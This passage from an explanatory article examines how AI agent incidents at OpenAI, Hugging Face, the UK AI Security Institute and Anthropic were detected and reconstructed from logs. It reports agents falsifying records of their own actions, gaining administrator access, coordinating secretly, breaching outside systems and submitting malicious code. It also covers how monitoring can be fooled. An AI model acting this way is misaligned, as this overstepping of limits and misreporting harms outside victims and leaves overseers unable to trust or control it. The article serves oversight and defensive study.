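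OpenAI's models were also less likely than others to conclude that the agents came from an AI company. The developers tested whether the models were protecting OpenAI by changing the records to point to Anthropic. OpenAI's models were about as reluctant as before, and the developers found no statistically significant bias towards any company. In a discussion of the results, they put the chance of a deliberate cover-up at about 5 percent. A general reluctance to name a culprit is more likely, but it would still distort an investigation that used only OpenAI's models.

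The benchmark leaves out much of what made the OpenAI investigation difficult. As one reader pointed out, Wijk and colleagues had to notice that their first transcripts were incomplete, ask for more, and decide which records to trust. The tested models received a fixed set of wiki pages and site records, with no agent transcripts. The developers suspect models aren't very good at asking for missing information. They expect much better results on narrow questions, such as whether a particular claim is true, but haven't tested this. If they are right, investigators should form the hypotheses themselves and have AI agents look for evidence for and against each one.

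### When the records may be false

An analyst can read every transcript correctly and still reach wrong conclusions if the transcripts are false. According to Wijk and colleagues, agents had deliberately falsified records in about 7 percent of the transcripts. The detected cases were small tests and easy to recognise, but the scan missed some cases the researchers already knew about, so the true share is probably higher.

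Log analysis normally checks what an agent writes against its tool calls, as in the leap-year example. If the agent can alter the record of those calls, the record is no longer an independent check, and a reader needs evidence that the agent couldn't have altered.

The investigators doubt that they missed large-scale falsification, because they would have expected to see attempts between the small tests and complete success. The argument is sensible, and the agents discussed their methods openly on the message board. But by 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied the board's messages, agents had gained administrator rights on a system that ran the package store. The investigators had no transcripts from those days. They think it unlikely that agents changed the messages in a way that matters, but they can't rule it out.

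Evaluators can make log entries much harder to alter by sending each one immediately to separate storage that accepts new entries but doesn't allow edits. They can also add to each entry a code calculated from the previous one, so that if someone changes an old entry, the code in the next entry no longer matches. Neither measure helps if an entry was false when the harness received it. For important questions, investigators need a second source, such as network traffic recorded outside the agent's computer.

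### What raised the alarm

Log searches have been much better at establishing the extent of an incident than at detecting it. At OpenAI, agents used the package store so heavily on 4 July that it failed, which prompted a security investigation the next day. A transcript in the logs from 26 June, over a week earlier, already showed an agent gaining administrator access to the store and discovering a message board there. OpenAI repaired the flaw, replaced the store and restarted its tests on 7 July, but agents were exchanging messages again the following day.

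Hugging Face, the victim of the attack, had no access to the agents' transcripts and relied on its own security records. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reports that AI helped the company detect the intrusion and later reconstruct it. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the analysis took hours instead of the usual days. The company first tried leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, on its own machines. This also kept the logs, which contained the attackers' data and stolen passwords, within the company.

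Wijk and colleagues ran into the same kind of safeguards, which OpenAI switched off for them. A company under attack may have no such arrangement with a provider and little time to negotiate one, so it would do better to choose a model in advance and check that it will read attack logs.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* explains that on 28 July 2026, network monitoring alerted the institute's security team to data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff looked at the agent's activity within minutes and found that it had submitted malicious code to a real open-source project. They stopped all related tests within an hour of the alert. The unsanctioned behaviour had begun on 25 July. A human maintainer had refused the code, and the institute has found no resulting harm.

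The institute then reviewed all 122 runs of the evaluation, using automated scans and expert readers. It found 19 unsanctioned actions across nine of the 43 runs with Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and one of the 35 runs with GPT-5.6 Sol. Network monitoring had pointed to only one of these ten runs, so finding the others required the log review. Because there were only 122 runs, experts could do much more of the reading themselves than the team at OpenAI could.

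The figures don't show how often Mythos 5 would behave this way elsewhere. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' safeguards against hacking. In some runs, faulty instructions led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. The runs also influenced one another, because one agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used. Anthropic has since published *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), its own study of the nine runs with its model, alongside an independent report.

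Anthropic's earlier incidents are the clearest case of incidents discovered through a log search. OpenAI's disclosure of the attack on Hugging Face prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own evaluation runs, and it found three in which Claude had reached real outside systems, as Fortune (2026) reported. No alert or complaint had led Anthropic to those runs.

That search also missed a set of transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company had used AI agents to find the relevant runs because it wanted to disclose any incidents quickly. In August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR, staff found others that had involved internet access. These contained a fourth incident, from January. It had been missed because the run was not in the set that Anthropic searched, not because a scanner had misread it.

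Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. It first filtered for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude read the 9.2 million transcripts that remained. This search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. Finding all four again is encouraging, but the sample is small, and a search that catches only half of such incidents would find all four about 6 percent of the time. All four also came from evaluations by the same outside partner with the same faulty setup, so the search might do worse on other kinds of incident.

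In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described less serious behaviour, such as submitting a sensitive form on a real website or getting around a restriction on paid data. Some cases involved websites of US government agencies, which Anthropic notified. It considers the real-world impact minimal. Anthropic says it observed these actions during tests and internal use, which could mean that a scanner flagged them or that an employee noticed something odd.

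According to the technology site TechSpot, the agents' activity on the German wiki lasted about six weeks, and outside researchers discovered it months later and reconstructed around 18,000 posts. They could do this without access to OpenAI's logs because the agents had left their messages on a public website. If the agents had used a private server, outsiders would probably never have known about the messages.

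Both Anthropic and the UK institute now want to catch such behaviour while a test is still running. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. If it flags an action, it blocks the tool call, ends the task and alerts a person. This can prevent harm, which a search of stored logs can't, but a false alarm ends a run that might have succeeded, whereas a reviewer can dismiss one in a stored log in a few minutes. Evaluators will need to record why each of these runs stopped, or they may later count them as agent failures.
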